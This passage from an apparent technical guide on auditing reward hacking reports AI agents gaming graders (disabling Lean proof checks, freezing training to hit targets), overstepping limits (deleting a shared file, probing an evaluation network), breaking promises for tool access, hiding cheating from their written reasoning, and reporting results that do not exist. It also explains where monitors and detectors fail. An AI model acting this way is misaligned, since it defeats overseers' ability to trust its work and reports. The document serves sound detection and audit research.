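where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. In this example, an impressive-looking agreement of 95% gives a kappa of only 0.47. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, report a kappa of 0.78 for human reviewers deciding whether a coding trajectory contained a hack.

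Language models can do most of the labelling, but agreement between models is weaker evidence because they may make the same mistakes. The three best models in that study agreed with one another about as well as the people did, with a kappa of 0.81, but none detected hacks reliably. Auditors should therefore compare a sample of the model's labels with human labels.

### Finding behaviour that nobody listed

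Labellers who work from a list of known hacks may overlook a new one. They need a label for suspicious behaviour that fits no category, and somebody has to read those cases afterwards. When Zheng and colleagues recorded which weakness had made each exploit possible, 43% of the cases fit none of their categories. About half of these were attempts that relied on a weakness the grader didn't have. In another fifth, the grader loaded the agent's file in a way that let code in the file run during grading, a weakness the researchers had not anticipated.

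Comparing several attempts at the same task also helps, because an unusual route to the reward stands out next to ordinary ones. Security logs can reveal behaviour that auditors weren't looking for. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a hacking task that a configuration mistake had made impossible. The model being tested ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert.

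### Why the trajectory alone may not be enough

Zheng and colleagues tested whether a language model could identify hacking from the task, the trajectory and the final result, without the grader's code or any record of what the grader had received. The sample apparently contained 40 hacked and 40 honest trajectories. The model was right 36.4% of the time, missed 65% of the hacked trajectories, and flagged 62.5% of the honest ones.

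The model flagged honest trajectories more often than hacked ones. The researchers conclude that trajectories alone don't carry enough information for reliable detection, but a model with no information should still get about half of a balanced sample right. A score this far below half suggests that the model and the labellers also disagreed about what counts as hacking.

One of the hacked trajectories shows what the missing records add. An agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof. It tried to tamper with stored build files but abandoned the attempt. It also submitted a proof file with a setting that switched off the check, and the grader accepted the false proof. The trajectory contains both attempts. The grader's code shows which could have affected the result, and the record of what the grader received shows that only the altered proof file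 reached it. For other tasks, auditors may also need the environment's configuration to tell whether an exploit was possible.

With such records, BenchShield was right in 96.0% of the cases it decided. It gave no verdict on 18 of the 144 cases, and if those count as failures, its accuracy was 84%. The cases differed from those in the trajectory-only test, and 34 were replays of reference solutions, so the results of the two tests aren't directly comparable. The full analysis costs $5 to $10 per case, which is affordable for a sample but not for every trajectory in a large training run.

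### How well detectors do on benchmarks

Deshpande and colleagues built a benchmark of 517 coding trajectories, 249 of them without hacks. A language model generated the trajectories, and software engineers checked them. The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it was given trajectories one at a time and 63% when it could compare several. All the detectors did better when most trajectories in a group contained no hacks. They often classified a hack as acceptable because the user in the conversation had accepted the result or because the agent had disclosed its shortcut.

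GPT-5.2's 63% is an average of F1 over the hacked and honest classes, not the share of hacks it found, although the paper sometimes describes it that way. F1 combines recall with *precision*, the share of flags that are correct, so detectors with similar scores can make very different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was right every time it flagged a trajectory but missed most of the hacks.

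Li, Jin and colleagues tested detectors on much longer trajectories from machine-learning research tasks. Their benchmark, HackBench, has 169 trajectories, with a median length of over a million characters and 264 commands. Usually only one command in a trajectory is a hacking command, and the detector had to identify exactly which commands were. Claude Opus 5 did best, finding an average of 72.6% of the hacking commands per trajectory, with a precision of 69.7%. The weakest of the eight models found 33.0%.

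Recall on real hacks could be lower. In 128 of the trajectories, a language model had inserted the hack into an honest run and edited later outputs to match. The other 41 hacks occurred naturally, but the researchers found them by having GPT-5.6 Sol screen a larger set, so the benchmark excludes any hacks the model missed. HackBench also contains no honest trajectories, so it can't measure a detector's false alarm rate.

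Another approach is to plant weaknesses in the environment so that a simple program can record every use of them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) did this in text-based games by giving agents access to a file system containing, for example, a hidden solution or the game's source code with a deliberate bug. The program flagged a hack whenever an agent opened the solution or exploited the bug. On average, twelve models used at least one planted weakness in 17.2% of trajectories, each consisting of three games.

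Developers can use such trajectories to measure a detector's false alarms as well as its recall. But the program mislabels some of them, because it also counts an agent that opened a file just to see what was in it.

### What a clean audit establishes

Suppose the auditors examine *n* random trajectories and find no hacks. If the true share of hacks is *h*, the chance of this result is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *h* at which that chance falls to 5%, which is approximately

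*h* = 3/*n*.

With 300 trajectories, the bound is 1%. This assumes that the auditors would recognize every hack. If they catch only a share *r*, the bound becomes

*h* = 3/(*nr*).

For 300 trajectories, the bound rises from 1% to 1.7% if *r* = 0.6, and to 2.9% if *r* = 0.35, the recall of Zheng and colleagues' trajectory-only model.

The recall is also an estimate. If a detector caught 24 of 40 known hacks, its measured recall is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 43% to 75%. Using the lower end raises the bound to 2.3%. The formula also assumes the trajectories are independent. In one of Roth and colleagues' experiments, agents played ten games in a row and remembered the earlier ones, and an agent that had hacked once almost always hacked again. Ten such games provide much less information than ten separate attempts. The same problem arises when many sampled trajectories come from a few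 tasks.

False alarms bias the estimate in the other direction. If the detector flags a share *q* of all trajectories and a share *f* of honest ones, rearranging the formula given earlier for the logged share of hacks yields

*h* = (*q* − *f*)/(*r* − *f*).

Suppose it flags 15 of 300 trajectories, so *q* is 5%. With *r* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.03, the estimated share of hacks is 3.5%. If *f* were also 5%, the estimate would be zero, so a small error in *f* can change the conclusion. The correction also requires *r* to be larger than *f*, which was not true of the trajectory-only model.

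When hacks are rare, it is usually better for people to read every flagged trajectory. In its analysis of agent evaluations, NIST, the US standards agency, used human review to confirm each successful case of cheating it reported, and warned that its tool could still have missed some. If reviewers confirm 6 of the 15 flags, the confirmed share is 2%, and dividing by a recall of 0.6 gives an estimate of 3.3%. If they confirm none, the bound of 3/(*nr*) applies again.

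To estimate recall on their own trajectories, auditors also have to read some that the detector did not flag. Suppose it flags 500 of 10,000, and auditors find hacks in 60 of the 100 flagged trajectories they read and 2 of the 200 unflagged ones. This suggests about 300 hacks among all the flagged trajectories and 95 among the rest, for a recall of 76%. But finding 2 in 200 is compatible with a true share anywhere from 0.1% to 3.6%. Even if there are exactly 300 hacks among the flagged trajectories, recall could be as low as 47% or as high as 96%. Reading more unflagged trajectories helps most, because most of the uncertainty comes from them.

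### The agent's written reasoning

A language model's trajectory often includes reasoning that it writes before it acts. An stated intention to cheat in that reasoning is strong evidence of hacking, but the lack of one is only weak evidence of honest work. AISI found that models often cheated without discussing it, and sometimes considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. Claude Opus 4.7, which adjusts how much it reasons before each action, rarely wrote anything about the action that broke the rules. Asking the models afterwards was also unreliable, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

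In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied hacks that a model doesn't mention. In one experiment, they disguised the correct answer to a mathematics problem as the problem's ID number. The model reached the correct answer, 6, through plausible steps that never mentioned the ID. Without the ID, it answered 5. To identify such hacks, they replaced the hinted answer with a wrong one and checked whether the model still got the problem right.

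A language model that read the reasoning detected such hacks poorly, with an F1 of about 40% on logic questions and 10% on programming tasks. The researchers' method reached about 80% on both. It calculates how the model's weights would have to change to make a given response more likely, compresses the result into a short list of numbers, and sorts the responses into two groups. A judge then looks at 16 examples from each group and decides which group contains the hacks. The method needs access to the model's weights, which outside auditors often lack. It also became less accurate on the mathematics problems once more than 90% of responses were hacks. The language models it outperformed were from the older Qwen2.5 family, so a current model might do better at reading the reasoning.

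Training can make written reasoning less informative. If developers accidentally apply a penalty for shortcuts to the model's reasoning, the model may learn to stop mentioning its shortcuts instead of giving them up. Developers could easily mistake the drop in mentioned shortcuts for an improvement. If the share of shortcuts the model doesn't mention rose from 10% to 40%, a monitor that caught every mentioned shortcut and no others would find 90% of the shortcuts before the change and 60% after it.

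Developers who use an agent's written reasoning as evidence must therefore state in the package whether that reasoning ever affected a reward. They must report accidental penalties and any detector that read the reasoning and could cancel a reward, like the one that taught Lu and colleagues' agent to describe its shortcuts as ordinary engineering.

### Published cheating rates

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating here covers interfering with the scoring, meeting the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose, and overstepping limits on what the agent may do. In one case, an agent supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large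 file that another team was still using. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reported the figures for Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios, so a scenario in which the agent always cheats adds 4 percentage points to the rate. A rate of 4.1% could mean that a model cheats almost every time in one kind of situation or occasionally in many. Roth and colleagues found large differences between situations in their games. GPT-5.4, for example, never opened a hidden solution but exploited a planted bug in 28% of trajectories.

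AISI defines cheating as trying to reach a task's goal by an unintended route, through an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the attempt succeeds. Every model it tested on cybersecurity tasks sometimes tried to cheat, and more capable models did not consistently do so more often. AISI regards its rates as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cases. It also reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results and, to its knowledge, no successful cheating has affected those results.

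AISI reports that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Roth and colleagues cite an earlier METR evaluation, which found reward hacking in 30% of o3's runs on a set of machine-learning research tasks in 2025. METR's more recent work includes a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Li, Jin and colleagues report that some agents froze part of the model or stopped training the moment it reached the target score. METR needed the contest's human maintainer to decide which of these gains were legitimate.

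## Testing whether the agent follows its grader or its users

A trajectory audit can find a hack only if the agent hacked. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) describes a model that notices it could hard-code the answers to some unit tests, reasons that graders would probably catch this, and doesn't do it. If it writes a real solution instead, its trajectory contains no exploit. The code works, so the model does well on held-out tests and beats its starting model. It also beats a random-reward control, because it learned from correct verdicts. Even a goal-separating test, such as moving the coin in CoinRun, may not expose this model, because the test has a grader too, and the model may correctly predict what that grader rewards.

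The model is still reward-seeking, and changing its belief that graders would catch it would reveal this.

### Why the prompt is a poor place to change a belief

The easiest method is to state in the prompt that the grader prefers one coding style and the user another, swap the preferences in a second prompt, and compare the results. This can expose an agent that strongly favors its grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number. The prompt also contained stray metadata indicating that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model returned 4.

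A capable model may recognize a conflict between its grader and its users as a test. In one of the researchers' examples, a model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that choice, so its answer looked loyal to users even though its reasoning was aimed at reward.

When Højmark and colleagues used prompts to compare an early and a late o3 checkpoint, the behavioural gap didn't grow from the early checkpoint to the late one, and it shrank on many comparisons. Five other prompt-based tests showed no consistent direction of change. The gap also depended on where the preferences appeared, with the o3 checkpoints reacting most to preferences in the user's message and GPT-5.5 to those in the developer's instructions. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would reduce its gap even if it were no less reward-seeking.

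The researchers' case against prompts is partly circular, because they fault prompts for missing a rise that they expected and that their own method found. A better reason to distrust prompts is that the results depend on placement. Moving a sentence from one part of the prompt to another shouldn't change how reward-seeking a model appears.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues instead put the belief into the model's weights through *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which is further training on invented articles, memos and textbooks written as if some fact were true. The method has five steps:

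1. **Choose a neutral feature with two exclusive options.** For example, a Python program can build a list with a loop or with a comprehension, a compact one-line form. Neither is more correct.
2. **Describe two opposite worlds.** In one, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. In the other, the preferences are reversed.
3. **Generate the documents.** A language model writes about 4,600 documents for each party's preference. They describe what each party prefers but never show an AI model acting on it, because the trained model might simply imitate that behaviour.
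4. **Fine-tune two copies of the model**, one on each world, with about 20 million tokens per copy.
5. **Give both copies the same programming tasks**, without mentioning anybody's preferences, and count how often each copy uses comprehensions.

Write *G* for the grader, *D* for the opposing party, *f* for the feature and ¬*f* for its opposite. *R*(*G*_f, *D*_¬f) is the rate of *f* in the copy trained on documents in which the grader prefers *f* and the other party prefers ¬*f*. The log-odds gap is

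Δ = logit *R*(*G*_f, *D*_¬f) − logit *R*(*G*_¬f, *D*_f),

where logit *p* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A positive gap means that behaviour followed the grader, and a negative one that it followed the other party. The researchers use log-odds because a difference in percentages can hide a strong effect near the limits. A model that already uses comprehensions 95% of the time can increase that rate by only 5 points. They also add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count, so that a rate of 0% or 100% doesn't produce an infinite value.

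The opposing preference is needed because, if the documents covered only the grader, a model that started using comprehensions might have inferred that users want them too. Early experiments ran into this problem. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU regulation that favoured comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, and used comprehensions. When the documents covered only one party, the model's behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever party it was, so the method couldn't identify whom the model was trying to please.

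### Checks on models with known targets

To test whether the two-party version could identify this, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, every model's gaps favoured its own target. For example, when the documents set the grader against users, the grader-pleasing model's use of comprehensions changed by 81 percentage points between the two worlds.

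The method was less successful with the user-pleasing model. On three of the four sets of tasks, its average gap slightly favoured the grader over users. The researchers attribute this to the model rather than the measurement, since gpt-oss-120b favoured the grader before this training and the user-pleasing model had learned its target least well. This explanation is plausible, and the training did move the gaps towards users. But a developer who applied the method to an unfamiliar model would have seen only a small gap in the grader's favour, with no known target to compare it with.

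Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained by reinforcement learning to hack coding tasks. In gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour on comprehensions rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 after it. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood had independently judged that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly. The documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned, so the increase suggests that the training made them more sensitive to graders in general and did not just teach them to edit test files.

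### The promise experiment

The main experiments used checkpoints from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each of four checkpoints, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of parties and two directions of the swap. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, the fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap between the grader and each of the other three parties grew in the grader's favour during training. Gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority.

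The rise was clear on short Python tasks, but on one set of tasks that combined programming with ethical dilemmas, the estimated probability that the grader's advantage over users had grown was only 17%.

Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The agent needed a restricted file-editing tool to finish a task, but could get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One copy of each checkpoint had learned from documents that the grader rewarded completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other copy had learned that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership demanded completing tasks at all costs. The rates below show how often the agent broke its promise.

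| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

For the late checkpoint, logit 0.87 is 1.90 and logit 0.09 is −2.31, a gap of 4.21. For the early one, the logits are −0.41 and −1.15, a gap of 0.75. Raising *e* to the power of each gap gives the odds ratio, so believing that the grader rewarded completion multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 at the late checkpoint and by about 2 at the early one. With about 300 attempts per condition, the sampling error is roughly ±0.5 for the late gap and ±0.35 for the early one, far too small to explain the difference between the gaps.

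The late checkpoint had already broken its promise about as often before it trained on any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it honest, even though the same documents said that the leadership wanted the task completed. A developer who tested this model only where it expected a grader to check for honesty could easily have concluded that it was trustworthy. The researchers found the same pattern in a second task, where the agent faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

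### Other explanations for the rise

The late checkpoint might have followed the documents more because it recalled them more often. Both checkpoints could state the planted preferences when asked directly, but seldom mentioned them while working. On ten of the 14 task sets, the late checkpoint mentioned the planted information in about 11% of the attempts with the longest reasoning, compared with about 1% for the early one.

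Højmark and colleagues therefore recalculated the gaps using only attempts in which the model's reasoning recalled a preference correctly. The late checkpoint still had the larger gap against each of the other parties, with an estimated probability of at least 99.7% in each case. Memory alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result. However, this evidence is weaker than it would seem from the 99.7% figure, because the check kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's attempts on each of those ten sets of tasks, and attempts in which a model happens to think about graders may be unusual in other ways.

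The models also almost never mentioned the preferences of users, the leadership or the EU while working. This weakens the contrast, because a model that recalls only the grader's preference may assume that users share it. The researchers argue that models recall best the party they are trying to please, so poor recall of users may itself be a sign of reward-seeking. As evidence, they report that a model trained only on documents about a neglected party had nearly perfect recall of that party's preference. Still, a package that uses this method should report how often the model recalled each party's preference, and give the gap separately for attempts in which it recalled both.

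Training on the documents can also change more than the intended belief. The three models with known targets acted for their target in 67–72% of test scenarios before this training and in 37–46% afterwards. Højmark and colleagues didn't compare the original and fine-tuned models on a broad set of unrelated tasks. Each rate in the main results comes from a single fine-tuned copy. In a repeat of one setting with a smaller model, five copies differed by only 4 points at the end of training. But any two copies shared more than 80% of their documents, so copies trained on independently generated sets would probably differ more.

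The evidence that reinforcement learning made o3 more reward-seeking comes from one run without safety training, tested mostly on short programming tasks. The result may not hold for released models or for long projects. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports no such effect in an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after RLVR.

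This could mean that Olmo's training didn't produce reward-seeking, or that the planted beliefs influenced its behaviour too little. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model would be ambiguous. Developers can reduce the ambiguity by training a copy of their own model to seek high scores from the grader and running the same test on the copy. If the test detects reward-seeking in the copy but not in the original, the null result is much more convincing.

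### Evidence from the model's internals

Researchers can also look for a representation of the grader in the model's *activations*, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. A linear *probe* calculates *w*·*a* + *b*, where *a* is a list of activations, and classifies a concept as present if the result is high enough. Researchers fit *w* and *b* to examples in which they know whether the concept is present.

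Højmark and colleagues summarize two such findings from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. For Claude Opus 4.8, an activation monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, probes showed that the model represented easily exploited environments differently from others, and this difference grew during training.

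The 5% figure depends on the monitor's error rates, just as a logged hacking rate depends on the detector's. If the monitor caught 90% of real cases and wrongly flagged 4% of the other episodes, the true share would be only about 1.2%. Awareness of a grader also doesn't show that a model follows it, since the model might represent the grader and still do what the user wants.

Anthropic's *steering* experiment on Fable 5 is stronger evidence because it tests cause and effect. Researchers steer a model by adding or subtracting a chosen pattern in its activations while it runs. Steering against Fable 5's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward, which suggests the model had been using this representation to earn reward. But almost any large disturbance can make a model perform worse, so developers who rely on such a result should also steer by the same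 amount in random directions, and check whether the model still does the task as users intend.

### Blind audits of planted objectives

The belief test requires investigators to suspect reward-seeking in advance. In an *auditing game*, one team trains a model with a hidden objective and other teams try to discover it without knowing what to look for. Because the first team knows the answer, the game measures how good the auditors are.

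Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether teams could discover a model's hidden objective in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They first trained the model on documents about supposed errors in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited others that it had only read about, so it had learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models rate highly. Three of the four teams discovered this. They examined the training data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which break the model's activations down into more interpretable features. The team that failed could only send the model prompts and read its answers.

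The game is encouraging for auditors with full access, but it made the objective easier to find than it would normally be. The objective came from documents that described it, so auditors could find it by searching the training data. An agent that became reward-seeking through reinforcement learning alone might have no such documents in its training data.

*AuditBench* (2026) extends the idea to 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users' opinions or opposing AI regulation, and not to admit it when asked. An investigating agent, itself a language model, audited them with different sets of tools. Some tools that revealed useful evidence when tested on their own did not help the agent reach the right conclusion. The agent did best with tools that used other models to generate varied prompts, and less well with tools that inspected the audited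 models' internals.

Success also depended on how the model had learned the behaviour. Behaviours learned from synthetic documents were easier to find than those learned from demonstrations, and stronger training against confession made behaviours harder to find. Developers therefore can't assume a tool that works on planted objectives will work on ones that arise in ordinary training, or that a probe with a good score will improve the audit as a whole.

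A clean audit is stronger evidence when the auditors have a higher success rate on comparable models. Suppose the auditors find 60% of planted objectives and never raise a false alarm. If the developers initially put the chance of a hidden objective at 20%, a clean audit should lower their estimate to about 9%. If the auditors find only 20% of planted objectives, the estimate should fall only to about 17%.

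### Whether varied training makes reward-seeking more likely

These tests find reward-seeking after it has developed, but developers would also like to know which kinds of training produce it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics the idea that a behaviour's frequency after reinforcement learning depends on its frequency beforehand and on how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. Predictions of changes in behaviour were more accurate when they used both quantities than when they used starting frequency alone. A related equation, in which the reward rises in proportion to the spread of rewards within a group, predicted gains that had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 training runs.

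Developers could apply the same idea to reward-seeking by sampling attempts from the starting model, marking those in which the model reasons about the grader, and comparing their rewards with those of other attempts at the same tasks. If the marked attempts get higher rewards, training will probably make such reasoning more common. This comparison would miss reasoning that the model doesn't write down.

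Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general framework called *trait selection decomposition*, which measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It predicts that, with fixed computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that each update takes place in one environment and multiplies the weight of any strategy that earns reward there by 1.01. At the start, a trick that works in only one environment has 100 times the weight of reasoning about the grader, which works in every environment. If all 1,000 updates take place in the trick's environment, both weights grow equally and the ratio doesn't change. If the updates are spread evenly over ten environments, the trick's weight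 grows in only 100 updates, while the weight of reasoning about the grader grows in all 1,000 and ends up about 77 times the trick's.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with an earlier toy model. Even when reward-seeking starts out rarer, adding enough variety to training can make it dominant. Both arguments depend on what the model learns about graders in one environment carrying over to others. If it doesn't, reasoning about the grader is just another strategy that works only in the environment where it was learned.

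The prediction is a problem for developers because the varied training that corrects goal misgeneralization may also teach a language model that pleasing the grader always earns reward. The o3 results don't test this because they compare earlier and later points in one run, not narrow training with varied training. A direct test would train two copies of the same starting model with equal computing power, one on a few environments and the other on many, and measure the contrastive gap in both.

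## Tying each claim in a write-up to an artefact

Tests like these produce thousands of files, but most readers see only a few pages of text, and the text can be wrong even when the files are right. He, Liu and Chen (2026), in *From Prose to Properties*, found a paper which states that its method trains 8.4 times faster than a baseline. The paper's tables list training times of 5,128.3 and 592.1, a ratio of 8.66. The 8.4 figure matches the paper's first version, so somebody probably updated the table but not the sentence.

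*Traceability* makes such errors easy to find. A traceable write-up links each number or comparison to a stored file, the command that derives it from the file, and the run that produced the file. For example, to trace the smaller *Tulu 3* model's 3.3-point gain on GSM8K, a reader needs the scored answers of the starting model and the final checkpoint, the command that turns them into 84.3% and 87.6%, and the identifier of the training run. Ideally the command also writes the number into the text, so that the text updates when the result changes.

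### Four properties to check separately

A reported number can be fully traceable to its artefacts and still mislead readers, because each traceability check covers only part of what they need to know.

| Property | How to check it | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The file is unaltered | Compare its hash with an earlier one | The file was wrong from the start |
| The number follows from the file | Run the command again | The file came from a different run |
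| The run happened as described | Repeat all or part of it | The experiment doesn't bear on the claim |
| The experiment supports the sentence | Compare the sentence with the controls, conditions and number of runs | A better experiment may give another answer |

Hashes secure only the first property. A matching hash shows that a file is the same as when somebody computed the hash, so it can't show whether a score was already false when the program wrote it. It also gives little protection if the developers could have replaced the file and the hash together. Depositing the hash with a third party as soon as the run ends prevents this.

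### The run manifest

A *run manifest* is a small file that identifies a run and everything that went into it.

| Entry | What to record | Problem it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Commit, uncommitted changes and exact launch command | The released code differs from the code that ran |
| Configuration | Every setting, including defaults | A library update changed a default |
| Data | Version, filters and hash | Two runs used different training tasks |
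| Environment | Versions of the task environment, libraries and drivers, and the hardware | A software change altered the result |
| Grader | Code version, or prompt and model version | One table mixes scores from before and after a repair |
| Seeds | Every seed, with its purpose | Supposedly independent runs share their randomness |
| Checkpoints | Hashes of the starting model and every saved checkpoint | The tests used a different checkpoint from the released one |
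| Runs attempted | Every run started, with its outcome | The reported run was the best of many |
| Exclusions | What the developers left out, why, and when they decided | A success rate omits inconvenient failures |

Verma designed each field of a manifest for language-model training to guard against a particular failure. One field is a hash of the chat template, the standard text that surrounds each prompt, because testing with a different template from the one used in training can give misleading scores. Another field marks a result as current, historical or retracted. But the manifest has no fields for the training grader's version, checkpoint hashes, exclusions or other runs attempted, so a reader couldn't tell from it whether a result was typical or the best of twenty runs.

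Two of Verma's experiments show why the details matter. In one, the developers were using a small extra network to speed up text generation by guessing several tokens ahead. When they ran the same models on a later version of the software, the acceptance rate of the guesses fell from about 0.283 to 0.0005. They couldn't establish that the new version was the cause because they had lost some of the original launch settings. In the other, a set of runs was labelled NVFP4, a 4-bit number format, but the hardware didn't support that format and the runs had used a different one, NF4. A manifest copied from the experimental plan would have repeated that mistake, so the training program should fill in the manifest from what it actually loads and executes.

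### A claim entry and its executable check

A manifest describes a run, but a write-up makes claims, and one claim may depend on several runs. *Agent-native research artifacts* are a format for storing research so that AI agents as well as people can work with it. Each claim in this format has its own entry. An entry for *Tulu 3* might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Statement | Reinforcement learning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's scores on GSM8K, MATH and IFEval |
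| Conditions | The final checkpoint and its starting model, tested with identical settings; no claim about other benchmarks |
| What would disprove it | On at least one of the three, the final checkpoint scores no higher than the starting model |
| Status | Supported |
| Supporting experiments | The evaluations of both checkpoints, with their score table, and the training run |

The format also has fields for a description of the evidence and for related claims. A person can follow this entry, but a program can't yet decide from it whether the claim is true. ARATest, a software library by He and colleagues, adds a declaration that makes the claim executable. In simplified form, the one for this entry would be:

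```
kind: comparative
compare: final checkpoint
with: starting model
relation: greater than
in scope: GSM8K, MATH, IFEval
outside scope: safety
```

The declaration contains no scores. ARATest reads them from the evidence table and stops if a name doesn't match exactly one cell. For each benchmark, it subtracts the starting model's score *b* from the final checkpoint's score *a* and compares the size of the difference with

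ε = max(*u*ₐ, *u*_b)/2,

where *u*ₐ and *u*_b are the units of the last decimal place shown. If the difference is smaller than ε, the result is inconclusive. On GSM8K, the difference is 3.3 and ε is 0.05. The gains of 1.7 and 1.3 points on MATH and IFEval are also large enough, so the claim holds.

ARATest then examines the case outside the scope, where the comparison reverses: the model's safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5. This counts as a documented boundary of the claim because the statement lists the benchmarks it covers. If the statement had been only that training improved the model, the fall would have made it an over-claim.

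If a claim fails, ARATest saves the values that decided the result together with the declaration, so a reader can repeat the check without the rest of the archive. But a pass shows only that the sentence agrees with the table. The threshold ε allows for rounding but not for sampling error, so even a gain of 0.1 points would pass. The check also would not detect that the *Tulu 3* developers selected the checkpoint partly by its MATH and IFEval scores.

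### How well executable checks work

He and colleagues tried ARATest on 243 claims from 33 research artefacts. Only 54 of the claims (22%) received a declaration that covered the whole claim and connected to stored evidence. Of those, 32 held, 8 failed and 14 were inconclusive. Most of the remaining claims needed another kind of verification, such as a mathematical proof. The researchers had designed the library around these same claims, so it may cover a smaller share of the claims in new papers.

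Four of the eight failures came from the original papers or their data, including two clear numerical errors that the authors confirmed. The other four arose when software converted the papers into artefacts, for example by swapping two column headings. Developers can avoid many conversion errors by writing the entries while they do the research. They should also store unrounded values, because rounding prevented an exact check of seven inconclusive claims that agreed with every printed number. For instance, a gain of 21.8 points calculated as 79.1 − 57.3 could be anything from 21.7 to 21.9.

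The researchers also made 553 changes to numbers in two papers' tables, each of which made a claim false. ARATest detected them all. A language model given the same evidence identified 342, and one with a calculator identified 319. In 127 of the first model's 211 misses, it correctly rejected the claim but pointed to a different discrepancy. The comparison favours ARATest because it starts with a correct declaration, and writing one is the hard part. Only AI models reviewed the declarations, so nobody knows how many a human expert would accept.

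### Agents that report their own results

An AI agent that runs experiments and writes them up may report results that don't exist. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) proposes two gates to prevent this. Before a task runs, an *approval gate* checks that its plan names the required files, metrics and run identifier. Afterwards, a *verification gate* looks up the run in MLflow, a program for logging experiments, and checks that it finished and produced the files.

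Chen tested the system on eight tasks. An agent told to criticize its own work, but given no gates, claimed success on all eight without producing verifiable evidence for any. With only the verification gate, two tasks failed verification. With both gates, seven passed and the approval gate blocked the eighth. Chen counts the two failures under the single gate as false claims, even though the gate caught them, so the benefit of adding the approval gate is unclear. Also, although none of the seven verified tasks involved a false claim, the true rate of false claims could still be as high as 35%, at 95% confidence.

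The gates mainly check that evidence exists. They check a metric only if the plan requires it, and then only against a permitted range. Chen's introduction describes a report of 94.3% accuracy when the metrics file records 76.2%. If the permitted range were 70–100%, the run would pass even though the reported accuracy was wrong. An agent that can write to the log could also enter a false number in it.

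*Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes records that link a sentence reporting a result to the logged number. Suppose an agent's draft reports a gain of 4.2 points, but the experiment log shows a smaller one. The system extracts the sentence as a claim with its own identifier and links it to the row and value in the log. A checker compares the two numbers and records the verdict "unsupported" with both values. If the agent later corrects the sentence, the old claim and its verdict stay in the record.

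The proposal also keeps a sentence's origin separate from its evidence, because a sentence from an approved earlier draft isn't necessarily true. Yin and colleagues would also log rejected candidates and human interventions, which would help readers find the runs that a write-up omits. Their paper is a design with worked examples, so it doesn't yet show how many errors such records would catch.

### Checking that the run happened

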